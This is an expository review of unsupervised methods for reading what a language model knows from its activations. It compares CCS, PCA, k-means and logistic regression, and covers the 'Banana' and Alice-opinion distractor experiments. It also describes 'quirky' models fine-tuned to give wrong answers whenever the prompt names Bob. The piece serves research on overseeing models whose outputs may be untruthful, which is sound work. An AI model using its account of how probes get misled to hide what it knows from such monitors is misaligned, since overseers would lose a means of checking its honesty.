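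Small changes in the text can also make CCS miss information that a model's activations still contain. Roger appended a phrase after the answer, such as "That's right!", and took the activation at the new last position. On the final layer of GPT-J, this made CCS much less accurate but didn't affect logistic regression, so a linear probe could still recover the answers. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggested that the last layer of a model like GPT-J mainly holds what it needs to predict the next word, and that a distracting phrase changes what it needs.

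### PCA and k-means as tests of the loss

Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that almost all of the performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the CCS loss. He relied on results in the original paper by Burns and colleagues, where the PCA probe was about 97 per cent as accurate as CCS. A second method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate groups, was about 98 per cent as accurate as CCS. In the current version of the paper, this second method averages 70.2 per cent accuracy, almost the same as PCA, and both are about 98.5 per cent as accurate as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's analysis and largely agree with it.

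A ratio of raw accuracies makes almost any alternative to CCS look good, because even guessing would score 70 per cent of CCS's accuracy. PCA achieves 95 per cent of CCS's gain over the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and about 72 per cent of its gain over calibrated zero-shot prompting (2.9 of 4.0 points, from a baseline of 67.2 per cent). The small difference between PCA and CCS is real on all three scales, but the raw ratio makes the claim that the CCS loss hardly matters sound more decisive.

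The average also leaves out T0. T0 was trained on most of the test datasets, which makes its prompting score misleading, but that is a weaker reason to exclude it when comparing two probes on the same activations. On T0, CCS scored 77.6 per cent and PCA 65.3. Including T0 widens CCS's mean lead over PCA from 1.1 to 2.9 points. But the two-group method scored 79.0 per cent on T0, so including T0 narrows its mean deficit against CCS to 0.6 points. A different search objective can therefore match CCS even on a model where PCA does not.

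Emmons suggested that CCS might have its small lead over PCA because it includes a constant $b$, which PCA lacks. The constant cancels out of the final classification, so it cannot improve accuracy at that step, but it could still influence which direction the training reaches.

PCA's success does not show that the contrast pairs alone explain the accuracy of CCS, because PCA also searches for a direction. Random probes use the same pairs without a search, so they separate the effect of the format from that of the search. In the 20 combinations tested by Fry and colleagues, the format raises accuracy from 50 to 63.9 per cent, and the PCA search raises it to 73.1. Replacing PCA with CCS then lowers it by 2.1 points. In the seven combinations where CCS exceeds 90 per cent, random probes reach 73.3 per cent, PCA 90.2 and CCS 94.4. Selecting combinations this way favours CCS, yet its loss still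 contributes only about 4 points, compared with 17 for the search and 23 for the format.

Contrast-pair methods still depend on balanced answers when the loss is changed. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an unbalanced training set harms other contrast-pair methods as well as CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on larger models: T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used IMDB, BoolQ and DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, and counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make their errors independently, they should agree on a share of questions equal to

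$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Two methods that are each 90 per cent accurate would agree 82 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict in every case. The researchers took this as evidence that the consistency condition contributes little, since PCA was not designed around it.

Agreement above the level expected from independent errors is weak evidence that two methods are related, because some questions are harder than others and even unrelated methods tend to fail on the same hard ones. Agreement between CCS and a random probe of similar accuracy would be a more informative reference. The observed agreement may also partly reflect the consistency term contained in the variance that PCA maximises.

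The comparison with k-means partly avoids the second difficulty. K-means places two centres among the differences, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats. It imposes no explicit condition on the two members of a pair, although it still works on their difference. It performed much like PCA in all of the experiments. On unmodified prompts, both did as well as CCS or better across the layers of Chinchilla, and at the layer used for the main results, their results varied less between seeds than those of CCS. These comparisons keep the format fixed and replace both the search and its objective, without reducing accuracy.

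### When consistency makes a difference

To find out which objective CCS approximates, Fry and colleagues built a simpler one with an adjustable balance. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ again be the projections of a pair's normalised activations on a direction of unit length. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{MD}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(s^+ + s^-)^2\right] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(s^+ - s^-)^2\right]$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The first term penalises pairs whose scores fail to cancel, and the second rewards pairs whose scores lie far apart. Expanding the squares gives

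$$L_{\text{MD}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[s^+s^-] + (2\lambda - 1)\left(\mathbb{E}[(s^+)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s^-)^2]\right)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, minimising this loss is the same as running PCA on the differences. At $\lambda = 1$, the loss measures only consistency, and a direction along which the activations do not vary is a perfect solution. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the second part vanishes, and the loss depends only on whether the two scores have opposite signs and how large their product is.

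The value of $\lambda$ that best reproduced the CCS directions was between 0.90 and 0.99 in every combination, so CCS behaves like a search for consistency with a slight preference for high variance. With $\lambda$ set this way, the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.63 with CCS probes, compared with 0.78 between separate CCS runs and 0.17 between PCA and CCS. PCA nevertheless had a higher average accuracy than CCS, which shows again that similar accuracy does not require a similar direction.

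Fry and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the labelled training questions. These probes averaged 75.6 per cent, 4.5 points above CCS. About four fifths of that gain comes from three combinations in which they chose $\lambda = 0$, which is PCA: BoolQ on the UnifiedQA encoder, and BoolQ and AG News on DeBERTa. The improvement comes largely from using labels to decide when to use PCA instead of CCS, so it is not a gain for unsupervised probing. The researchers acknowledge that their method currently needs labels to choose $\lambda$.

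PCA does not always do better than CCS. Schouten and Bloem compared the two methods at two positions in the text, using the same layer of Llama-2-7b as in their study of the loss terms. At the answer itself, PCA's accuracy was within one point of the median CCS run on the five datasets where CCS worked most reliably. At the full stop after the answer, PCA's accuracy collapsed on three of those five datasets.

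| Dataset | CCS, median of 30 runs (%) | PCA, first component (%) | Best of the first five components (%) | Closed-form method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 93 |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) | 99 |
| Amazon | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 |

CCS and PCA use the same data format here, and both search for a direction, so the accuracy gap must come from what they search for. Truth still had its own direction among the leading components of the differences within pairs, but something else varied more at that position, and PCA always takes the component with the most variance. CCS can pass over such a component if the two members of a pair do not receive opposite scores on it.

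Consistency can therefore add 36 to 47 points, but getting this gain does not require the original CCS loss. The closed-form method in the last column finds the direction along which the variance of the differences within pairs most exceeds the variance of the individual activations. This amounts to dropping the terms that make PCA favour high variance, and it corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$ in the loss of Fry and colleagues. The solution is an eigenvector, so the method needs no sigmoid, gradient descent or random starting point. The starting point matters on harder data. On SNLI, a textual-entailment dataset, the accuracy of CCS runs at the answer position ranged from 49 to 90 per cent depending only on where they started, while the closed-form method reached 82 per cent.

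## Logistic regression as upper limit and as competitor

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset that Fry and colleagues tested, supervised probes averaged 86.7 per cent accuracy and CCS averaged 71.0 per cent. The supervised probes had the advantage of learning from correct labels for the same kind of question that appeared in the test. Nobody has such labels in the situations that motivate unsupervised probing, so a more realistic competitor is a logistic regression trained on labels that people could supply, such as those for easier questions.

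### Two sources of labels

A logistic regression trained on correct labels from the test distribution provides a supervised ceiling, an estimate of how much information about truth a linear probe can read from the activations. On AG News it scored far above CCS, so the activations contained information that CCS failed to find. If both had scored 55 per cent, a better unsupervised search for a direction would probably not have helped. Scoring below the ceiling does not count against an unsupervised method, because the ceiling uses labels that the method's users don't have.

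The ceiling is only an estimate, since a probe trained on few labels can miss the best direction. The idealised Gaussian model from the discussion of random probes shows by how much. With $n$ labelled pairs, a researcher can estimate the truth vector $m$ by averaging $y_i\Delta_i$, which cancels much of the noise. The cosine between this estimate and $m$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{nr}{1+nr}}, \qquad r = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

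where $s$ is again the share of variance due to truth. With $s = 0.001$ in 1,024 dimensions, the best direction scores 84 per cent, but 600 labels yield a probe that scores only about 73. An unsupervised method with enough unlabelled pairs could beat such a "ceiling".

Logistic regression is a competitor when it is trained on labels that are available in practice. If it does better on the hard questions than the unsupervised method, there is little reason to use the unsupervised method there, even if that method far exceeds a random probe. Canavan and colleagues use a separate probe for each role, training the competitor on labelled number comparisons and the upper limit on labels from the target task. They found no technique that did reliably well on their stress tests.

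### Models that err when "Bob" is in the prompt

Mallen and colleagues compared unsupervised probes with a competitor of this kind. They fine-tuned eight base models: six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt names one of two characters, and the models learn to answer correctly if it is Alice and to apply a fixed wrong rule if it is Bob.

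Each of the 12 datasets has its own rule for Bob. When adding, Bob thinks the first digit of the sum is one higher than it is, so he accepts "3 + 29 = 42". He thinks a region's most populous city is its capital, and he accepts a claim about who wrote a book if the author's first name is right. The other datasets cover hemispheres, city populations, science questions, product reviews, textual entailment and four more kinds of arithmetic.

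The researchers also divided the questions into easy and hard ones. They measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number for most arithmetic, by population for cities, and by the number of reader ratings for books. For science questions, reviews and entailment, they used the average error of a range of Pythia models. They acknowledge that difficulty is hard to define, and their measure for city populations did not predict how well the models answered.

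The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which the model answers truthfully on easy questions that people can check but becomes unreliable on questions they cannot. The correct answer and the model's output differ on Bob's questions but nearly always agree on Alice's, so training does not steer the probe toward one or the other.

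Supervised and unsupervised probes both require choosing a layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose margin above 0.5 AUROC, measured on the kind of question used in training, was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. This choice also uses labels, but only for questions like those in the training set.

### Performance gap recovered

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues used performance gap recovered (PGR), which places a probe's score between two scores of the model's own output:

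$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{Bob}}}{A_{\text{Alice}} - A_{\text{Bob}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's AUROC on Bob's hard questions, measured against the correct answers. $A_{\text{Bob}}$ is the AUROC of the model's output on the same questions and averages 0.53. $A_{\text{Alice}}$ is the AUROC of the model's output on Alice's hard questions and averages 0.87. A PGR of 0 means the probe does no better than the model's unreliable output, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the model does when answering truthfully. $A_{\text{Alice}}$ is not a supervised ceiling, and a good probe can have a PGR above 1.

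Multiplying a PGR by the gap of 0.34 and adding 0.53 turns it back into an AUROC.

| Method | Training questions | Labels used | PGR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | all correct answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | sign only | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PCA probe | Alice, easy | sign only | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PCA probe | all | sign only | 0.36 | 0.65 |
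| CCS | all | sign only | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The logistic regression reads the activations of both members of each pair, so it has the same data format as CCS. Its lead of 0.21 in PGR, or about 0.07 in AUROC, comes mainly from the labels. (It also has a separate set of weights for each member, which gives it more freedom.)

The last two rows are more relevant to the case for unsupervised methods. Since CCS and PCA need no labels, they can also train on the hard questions and on Bob's questions, which logistic regression cannot do. This should have been their advantage, but it lowered both scores, and CCS ended up only 0.05 above the model's own unreliable output. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. A plausible explanation for the lower scores is that mixing the two characters makes another feature prominent: whether the named character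 would agree with the statement, which, like truth, takes opposite values within a contrast pair.

The results depend strongly on the wording of the prompts, which the averages do not show. For Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues compared the standard template with a random mixture of ten or more templates and with a mixture in which every prompt ends with the same question about factual correctness.

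| Method, PGR on Mistral 7B | One template | Mixture | Mixture with fixed final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| PCA, Alice's easy questions | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| PCA, all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

With the free mixture, the unsupervised probes lose their advantage over the model's output, while logistic regression loses very little. With the fixed final question, PCA trained on all questions scores slightly above logistic regression but below the difference in means, a simpler supervised probe that points from the average false example to the average true one. An unsupervised method that beats logistic regression may therefore still do worse than another probe trained on the same labels.

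### Where the ratio breaks down

PGR becomes erratic when the model is about equally accurate for Alice and for Bob, because the denominator is then close to zero. This happens with capitals and authors. The largest city in a region is often its capital, so Bob's rule usually gives the right answer.

Mallen and colleagues also tested transfer from all of Alice's questions to all of Bob's. On capitals, the model's output already scored 0.85 in Bob's contexts. If, for illustration, it scored 0.87 in Alice's, a probe with a respectable AUROC of 0.71 would have a PGR of −7. The published values for capitals range from 1.10 for logistic regression on contrast pairs to −7.01 for PCA, and the values for authors range from 2.04 to −1.96. Small errors in estimating the two reference scores can change such ratios greatly, so they are almost useless for judging the probes.

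For this reason, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROC values first and then compute the ratio. In the same comparison, this gives CCS a PGR of 0.66, whereas directly averaging the CCS ratios on eleven datasets gives −0.13.

A PGR of zero is also not the same as chance performance. On addition, the output scored 0.26 in Bob's contexts, well below 0.5, because Bob's answers tend to be the opposite of the correct ones. A coin flip, which scores 0.5, would recover 32 per cent of the gap if the model were perfect in Alice's contexts, and more if it were not. PGR on a single dataset therefore cannot replace a comparison with a random probe. The output's average score across the datasets is 0.53, close to chance, but only because its low scores on arithmetic offset its high scores on subjects like capitals.

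### Ten million random directions

The ten million random directions in these experiments are a fair reference for the supervised probes that read the same end-of-prompt activation. Logistic regression on that activation averaged a PGR of 0.68 across all models except the largest Pythia, compared with 0.76 on contrast pairs.

CCS and PCA use contrast pairs, so the same random directions are not directly comparable to them. Isolating the effect of training in these methods would require using random directions to score the differences within the same pairs, after the same step that removes information about which answer the prompt ends with.

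A large sample of random directions helps estimate how rare a good one is. If one draw in a thousand matches a trained probe, a large sample will show it, but ten draws almost certainly will not. The best of ten million draws is still not a sensible baseline, because picking it requires labels and uses them inefficiently. In the Gaussian model with $s = 0.01$ and 1,024 dimensions, the best of ten million directions would classify about 70 per cent of questions correctly, while averaging just ten labelled pairs gives a direction that reaches about 83 per cent.

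### A good ceiling can be a poor competitor

Logistic regression finds a direction that fits its training data but may transfer badly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why using an example where activations encode a second feature along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. If that feature varies in the training data, it adds noise to any score taken along the truth direction, so logistic regression tilts its direction away from the truth direction to reduce the interference.

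For example, suppose truth lies along $(1, 0)$ and the other feature along $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the other feature varies much more than anything else, the best classifier points along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the other feature and 37 degrees away from truth. This tilt helps as long as the same feature interferes in new questions. On a different subject, where different features vary, it may only add noise.

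For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the two directions have a simple relation. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ now denote the average activations of true and false statements, logistic regression converges on

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

while the difference in means omits $\Sigma^{-1}$ and so leaves out the tilt. Marks and Tegmark call this simpler approach mass-mean probing. They include the correction when the test statements come from the training dataset and drop it when they come from another one, so they use different probes for the two tasks.

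"The Geometry of Truth" compares logistic regression, mass-mean probing and CCS on three sizes of Llama-2, using simple statements about cities, translations and the order of numbers. For CCS, it pairs each statement with its opposite, such as a claim about a city with the same claim containing "not". It also trains a logistic regression on each test set as a supervised ceiling, which it calls an "oracle".

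On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, CCS transferred about as well as the two supervised methods. When trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, all three exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary. On the 7-billion-parameter model, mass-mean probing did worse than the other two. Marks and Tegmark had designed their main datasets to contain little variation besides truth, and an unsupervised search should work best on such data.

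The techniques differed more when Marks and Tegmark used the probes' directions to change the model's activations. They added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far this moved the model's preference for answering "TRUE" towards its level for true statements. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the preference reached that level. On the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on city statements and their negations, the effect was 0.85 for mass-mean probing, 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for CCS, although all three had similar accuracy on those statements. CCS, which uses no labels, was again close to logistic regression.

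On quirky models, the difference in means is only sometimes better than logistic regression. In an early, addition-only version of the study by Mallen and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression on the same activations. Across the 12 datasets, both methods had a PGR of 0.68, again excluding the largest Pythia. Since neither is reliably better, an unsupervised method should be compared with both.

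### Labels from another task

A competing logistic regression can also take its labels from a different task. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to extract a model's judgement of which of two texts is better, or which of two story endings makes more sense. Its six datasets cover news summaries, short stories and common-sense reasoning. The metric is the F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

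With 5,000 labelled examples from the same datasets as the test questions, supervised probes did better than PCA probes for every model tested. The improvement was larger for judgements of text quality than for common sense. Maiya and colleagues suggest that text quality is more subjective, so labels help a probe adapt to the raters' taste.

The order reversed when probes of Llama 3.1 70B were trained on one dataset and tested on another. PCA scored higher in 22 of the 30 combinations, supervised probes scored higher in five, and three were ties. PCA averaged 0.83 and the supervised probes averaged 0.73. On the ROCStories dataset of story endings, PCA scored 0.98 or 0.99 regardless of which dataset supplied its training pairs, while supervised scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.99.

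The supervised probes' performance depended heavily on the dataset that supplied their labels. Probes trained on ROCStories or on MCTACO, a dataset about the timing of events, matched PCA on average. Those trained on CaTeRS, which covers causal and temporal relations, averaged 0.65, while PCA on the same dataset averaged 0.83. An unsupervised probe can therefore beat a supervised one trained on labels from an unsuitable task, although someone with several labelled datasets could test which ones transfer well to the others.

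These experiments compare probes with prompting and fine-tuning, but not with random probes. A score of 0.99 on story endings suggests that the right ending is highly salient, so random directions might also do well there. The correct answers for text quality are human ratings, so a probe that predicts human opinion gets full credit.

### How many labels an unsupervised probe is worth

Maiya and colleagues fixed the number of labels at 5,000 for their main comparison, so their results do not show how many labels logistic regression needs to match an unsupervised probe. The Gaussian model does show what that number depends on.

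Suppose that $s = 0.01$ in 1,024 dimensions and PCA has 600 unlabelled pairs. Its first component is then about as close to $m$ as the average of 540 labelled pairs, so labels add very little. Even so, a supervised probe reaches 99 per cent accuracy with only 100 labels. At $s = 0.001$, a standard result on PCA in high dimensions implies that the first component starts to align with truth only once there are more than about 975 pairs. With 600 pairs, PCA scores far below the 73 per cent that a supervised probe can reach with 600 labels. If some other feature varies more than truth, as at the full stops that Schouten and Bloem tested, extra unlabelled pairs only make PCA more likely to select that feature, while a supervised probe can overtake PCA with a modest number of labels.

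Real activations can require far more labels than the favourable case. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained supervised probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and one million labels. One of their six tasks consists of short facts from Wikidata, such as the military branch a person served in. Each false version replaces the correct answer with one that is true of someone else, so the wording alone does not reveal the label.

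They describe a probe's error, defined as one minus its AUROC, as a function of model size and the number of labels. For a Qwen2.5 model with $M$ billion parameters, and a probe that reads all layers at every position, the error with unlimited labels is

$$E_\infty = 0.15\,M^{-0.22}$$

With $n$ labels, the error is

$$E = E_\infty + (0.5 - E_\infty)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + n\sqrt{M}}$$

The error starts at chance (0.5) and approaches $E_\infty$ as the number of labels grows. Larger models have a lower final error and approach it with fewer labels. The measured error falls halfway from 0.5 to $E_\infty$ after 8,200 labels on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and after 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model.

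Wu and Wei train no unsupervised probes, but solving their equation for $n$ gives the number of labels that would match an unsupervised probe with error $e$:

$$n = \frac{3400}{\sqrt{M}} \cdot \frac{0.5 - e}{e - E_\infty}$$

To match an unsupervised AUROC of 0.75, a supervised probe of this type needs about 16,000 labels at 0.5 billion parameters, 2,100 at 7 billion and 520 at 72 billion. If the unsupervised probe's error is at or below $E_\infty$, no number of labels is enough.

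These figures are rough and specific to the task. The fitted curve misses the Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst, and the constant 3,400 falls to 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 family. A simple logistic regression on the last position also approaches its final error with fewer labels than the larger probe does. On some public safety datasets, 32 labels are enough to come close to the maximum, often because the answer can be inferred from the words alone. An unsupervised probe might therefore save thousands of labels on one dataset and almost none on another.

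The label count should include any labels that the unsupervised method uses. Someone who checks 50 questions to choose a sign or a layer could train a supervised competitor on the same 50 labels.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same curve predicts an AUROC of 0.63 with 600 labels and 0.90 with a million. A researcher who stopped at 600 labels and treated the result as an upper limit would greatly underestimate how much truth information a probe could extract.

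### When people's labels are wrong

So far, the competing logistic regression has had correct labels, though they were few or came from elsewhere. The main objection to supervised probes is that people make systematic errors, so a probe trained on their labels may learn what people believe. Even correct labels do not rule this out, as with the two reporters in the vault example. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

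There is some evidence that supervised probes do pick up a labeller's mistakes. In the addition-only version of their study, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and then applied them in Alice's. On problems where the characters disagree, the probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers, even though the model now gave Alice's. The tendency was weaker than for probes trained in Alice's contexts and applied in Bob's, a difference the researchers attribute to their method of choosing a layer. These models had learned Bob's rule through fine-tuning, so the result does not show that ordinary models represent common human errors as clearly.

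Labels that only correlate with truth can cause a similar problem. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text and then tested them on factual statements. The probes were accurate on Spanish vocabulary, where true statements are usually the more probable text. They did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable, such as statements with "not".

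Unsupervised probes may share this weakness of supervised ones, because CCS and PCA look for a prominent feature that takes opposite values within contrast pairs, and what people believe is also such a feature. To answer the objection, an unsupervised method has to do better on the questions people get wrong. Suppose people label 90 per cent of questions correctly. A probe that copies their labels scores 90 per cent overall but is wrong on every question they mislabel. An unsupervised probe that is right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of question scores lower overall but corrects four fifths of those errors. A comparison that reports only overall accuracy would favour the first probe, even though the second does better on the questions people get wrong.

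The main experiment on quirky models doesn't quite test this objection. The model's output is unreliable on Bob's questions, but logistic regression is trained only on correct labels, so the errors that the objection describes never affect it. Its higher score shows that correct labels for easy questions are valuable, but not how well it would do if those labels contained systematic mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues found one advantage of CCS and PCA. In later layers, supervised probes often matched the model's output when it repeated Bob's errors, whereas the unsupervised probes rarely did. The unsupervised probes' scores on the type of question used in training also predicted how well they would transfer, which is useful when the target questions have no labels. These probes were less accurate, though, and the researchers suggest looking for a supervised method that also tends not to repeat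 Bob's errors. They add that a less accurate method can still be useful if its errors differ from those of other sources, because disagreements then show which answers need checking.

This design does not cover the harder case of a model that follows human judgement on every question, including the easy ones. Such a model's answers would depart from the truth only where people cannot check them. Mallen and colleagues leave this case to future work, because their models have truthful contexts from which a probe can learn.

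## Beating a random probe without tracking truth

A trained probe can beat random probes by detecting something other than truth. Suppose every question comes with the opinion of a character called Alice, who is right 80 per cent of the time. A probe that detects her opinion perfectly scores 80 per cent against the correct answers. If random probes average 65 per cent on the same questions, the trained probe beats them by 15 points, yet it is wrong on every question Alice gets wrong.

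The comparison with random probes shows whether a search found a better direction than chance would. Concluding that the probe found the model's knowledge takes three premises:

1. On questions with known answers, the trained probe is more accurate than random probes with the same inputs.
2. The difference is too large for luck, so training found the direction.
3. A direction that training finds, and that fits the known answers, must represent the model's knowledge.

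Premise 1 is a measurement, and enough random draws can establish premise 2. Premise 3 does not follow from either, and it fails. Burns and colleagues supported it by arguing that truth has a logical consistency that few other features share. If so, a search for consistency would find little besides truth.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. Let $h(q_i)$ be 1 or 0 for each question $q_i$, according to any rule at all. Define a probe by

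$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Inserting these values into the two terms of the loss gives

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The confidence term is zero because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ is always zero. The averaged prediction is

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\left[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right] = h(q_i)$$

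so the probe's answers simply reproduce the rule.

For example, let $h$ be 1 when the question begins with the letter A. The resulting probe correctly answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "No" to "Is 22+59=237?", but it also answers "Yes" to "Are whales fish?". The loss is zero on all three questions, even though the third answer is wrong.

A real probe's sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the probe can only approach this ideal. The second theorem covers such imperfect probes. For any probe $p$ and any yes-or-no classifier $g$, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss as $p$ and gives the same answers as $g$. This new probe keeps both of $p$'s probabilities for each question on which $p$ already agrees with $g$, and replaces each probability with one minus itself for every other question.

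This result needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term looks only for probabilities near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\, p^-,\, 1-p^+,\, 1-p^-\}^2$$

If a probe assigns 0.9 and 0.2 to the two cat texts, the symmetric loss is 0.01 for consistency plus 0.01 for confidence. Reversing the answer gives 0.1 and 0.8, with the same total loss of 0.02. Under the original loss, the total is 0.05 for the correct answer and 0.02 for the reversed one. A low loss is therefore not evidence that a probe's answers are true.

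### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but CCS trains only linear probes on a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues do not prove that a linear probe can express any given feature, or that training would find it. They argue that the outcome depends on inductive biases, meaning the preferences that the prompt, the model and the optimiser introduce, and that nobody has given a reason why these biases should favour knowledge.

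Linearity restricts CCS very little on the training questions. This follows from linear algebra and is not a result in the paper. With 600 training pairs there are 1,200 activations, each with 4,096 entries in GPT-J. Unless the activations have linear dependencies beyond those created by subtracting the group means, a linear probe can divide the training questions into any two non-empty groups with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

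Most of these probes would fail on new questions, because an arbitrary grouping has no pattern to carry over. A feature can lower a probe's accuracy on new questions only if the activations encode it linearly, and an unsupervised search is likely to select it only if it is prominent. Experiments would have to determine whether features other than truth meet both conditions.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

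Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting features in the prompts. They ran CCS, PCA, k-means and logistic regression with 50 random seeds each, and they report every seed, not only the CCS run with the lowest loss. Their lower reference was 50 random probes with the starting weights of CCS. Their upper reference, logistic regression, is less reliable because they scored it on its own training data.

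The simplest experiment uses IMDB film reviews and the Chinchilla model. Each text ends by calling the review "positive" or "negative", and the researchers added "Banana" after a random half of the questions and "Shed" after the rest. The unsupervised methods identified sentiment well without the extra word, but scored about 50 per cent with it. PCA and k-means instead scored highly at telling "Banana" from "Shed", and a substantial number of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, did so perfectly.

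The effect varied with the model and the dataset. On DBpedia, the correct choice was more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla's activations, so PCA and k-means still gave correct answers, while CCS sometimes detected the topic and sometimes the word. The added word affected the instruction-tuned T5 less than the original, although some CCS runs on the tuned model also detected the word.

A reader of the paper objected that CCS should not be able to learn "Banana". Both members of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both a probability of 1. The consistency term is then $[1 - (1-1)]^2 = 1$, its maximum. Taking the difference between the two activations should also cancel the word.

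Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer. It outputs 1 when either the text ends in "Banana" or the answer is "negative", but not both, which is an exclusive or (XOR).

| End of the text | Ends in "Banana" | Answer is "negative" | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | yes | no | 1 |
| negative. Banana | yes | yes | 0 |
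| positive. Shed | no | no | 0 |
| negative. Shed | no | yes | 1 |

The probe now assigns opposite values to the two members of every pair, so the loss is zero. Its averaged prediction is 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". This is the probe from the first theorem, with the added word as the rule $h$.

Normalisation does not remove the combination. Among the texts with the answer "positive", the combination is 1 for half and 0 for the other half, so subtracting their mean leaves the difference intact. A stronger normalisation that removed every combination of this kind would not help, because it would also remove truth. Whether a text is true likewise depends on both the review and the answer.

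A linear probe can use the combination only if the model encodes it in a direction of its own, because no straight line separates the cases of an exclusive or. The objector thought this very unlikely. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) describes how he set out to prove Shah wrong and ended up conceding the point. He took statements about cities and their negations, put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of them at random, and trained supervised probes on Llama-2-13B. The probes detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that information. They still did so after he subtracted separate means for the negated and unnegated statements, which stopped probes from detecting "not" itself.

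One commenter got weaker results with a different model and dataset. Supervised probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on each of two features but reached at most 75 per cent on their combination. Another suggested that models may compute these combinations only incidentally. If the presence of one feature slightly changes how a model encodes another, a probe in a high-dimensional space can detect the difference.

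Supervised probes can detect very faint features, so Marks's result does not show that such combinations are prominent enough to mislead CCS or PCA. Shah expected most of them to be much less prominent than basic features. But the combination in the "Banana" experiment must have been prominent, because PCA found it without labels.

### Alice's opinion

Because real datasets rarely contain anything as artificial as "Banana", Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction, adding "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review at random. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The unsupervised methods again scored poorly on the actual sentiment but predicted Alice's opinion accurately. This happened after one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla and the original T5, but only after several repetitions with the instruction-tuned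 T5.

Predicting what Alice thinks does not require representing her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may detect only whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

In a third experiment, the text implies Alice's opinion on the question without stating it. The task is to choose which of two topics fits a DBpedia text. Three worked examples show Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic is a company, with the explanation that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, nearly half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on all other topics. PCA and k-means usually still gave the correct answer.

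This experiment shows most clearly how a probe can beat random probes without tracking truth. Suppose a probe is correct on 90 per cent of other texts and 10 per cent of the company texts. On a test set with equal numbers of all 14 DBpedia topics, it would score 84 per cent. That could easily beat random probes, and the overall score would not reveal that the probe is wrong on most company texts.

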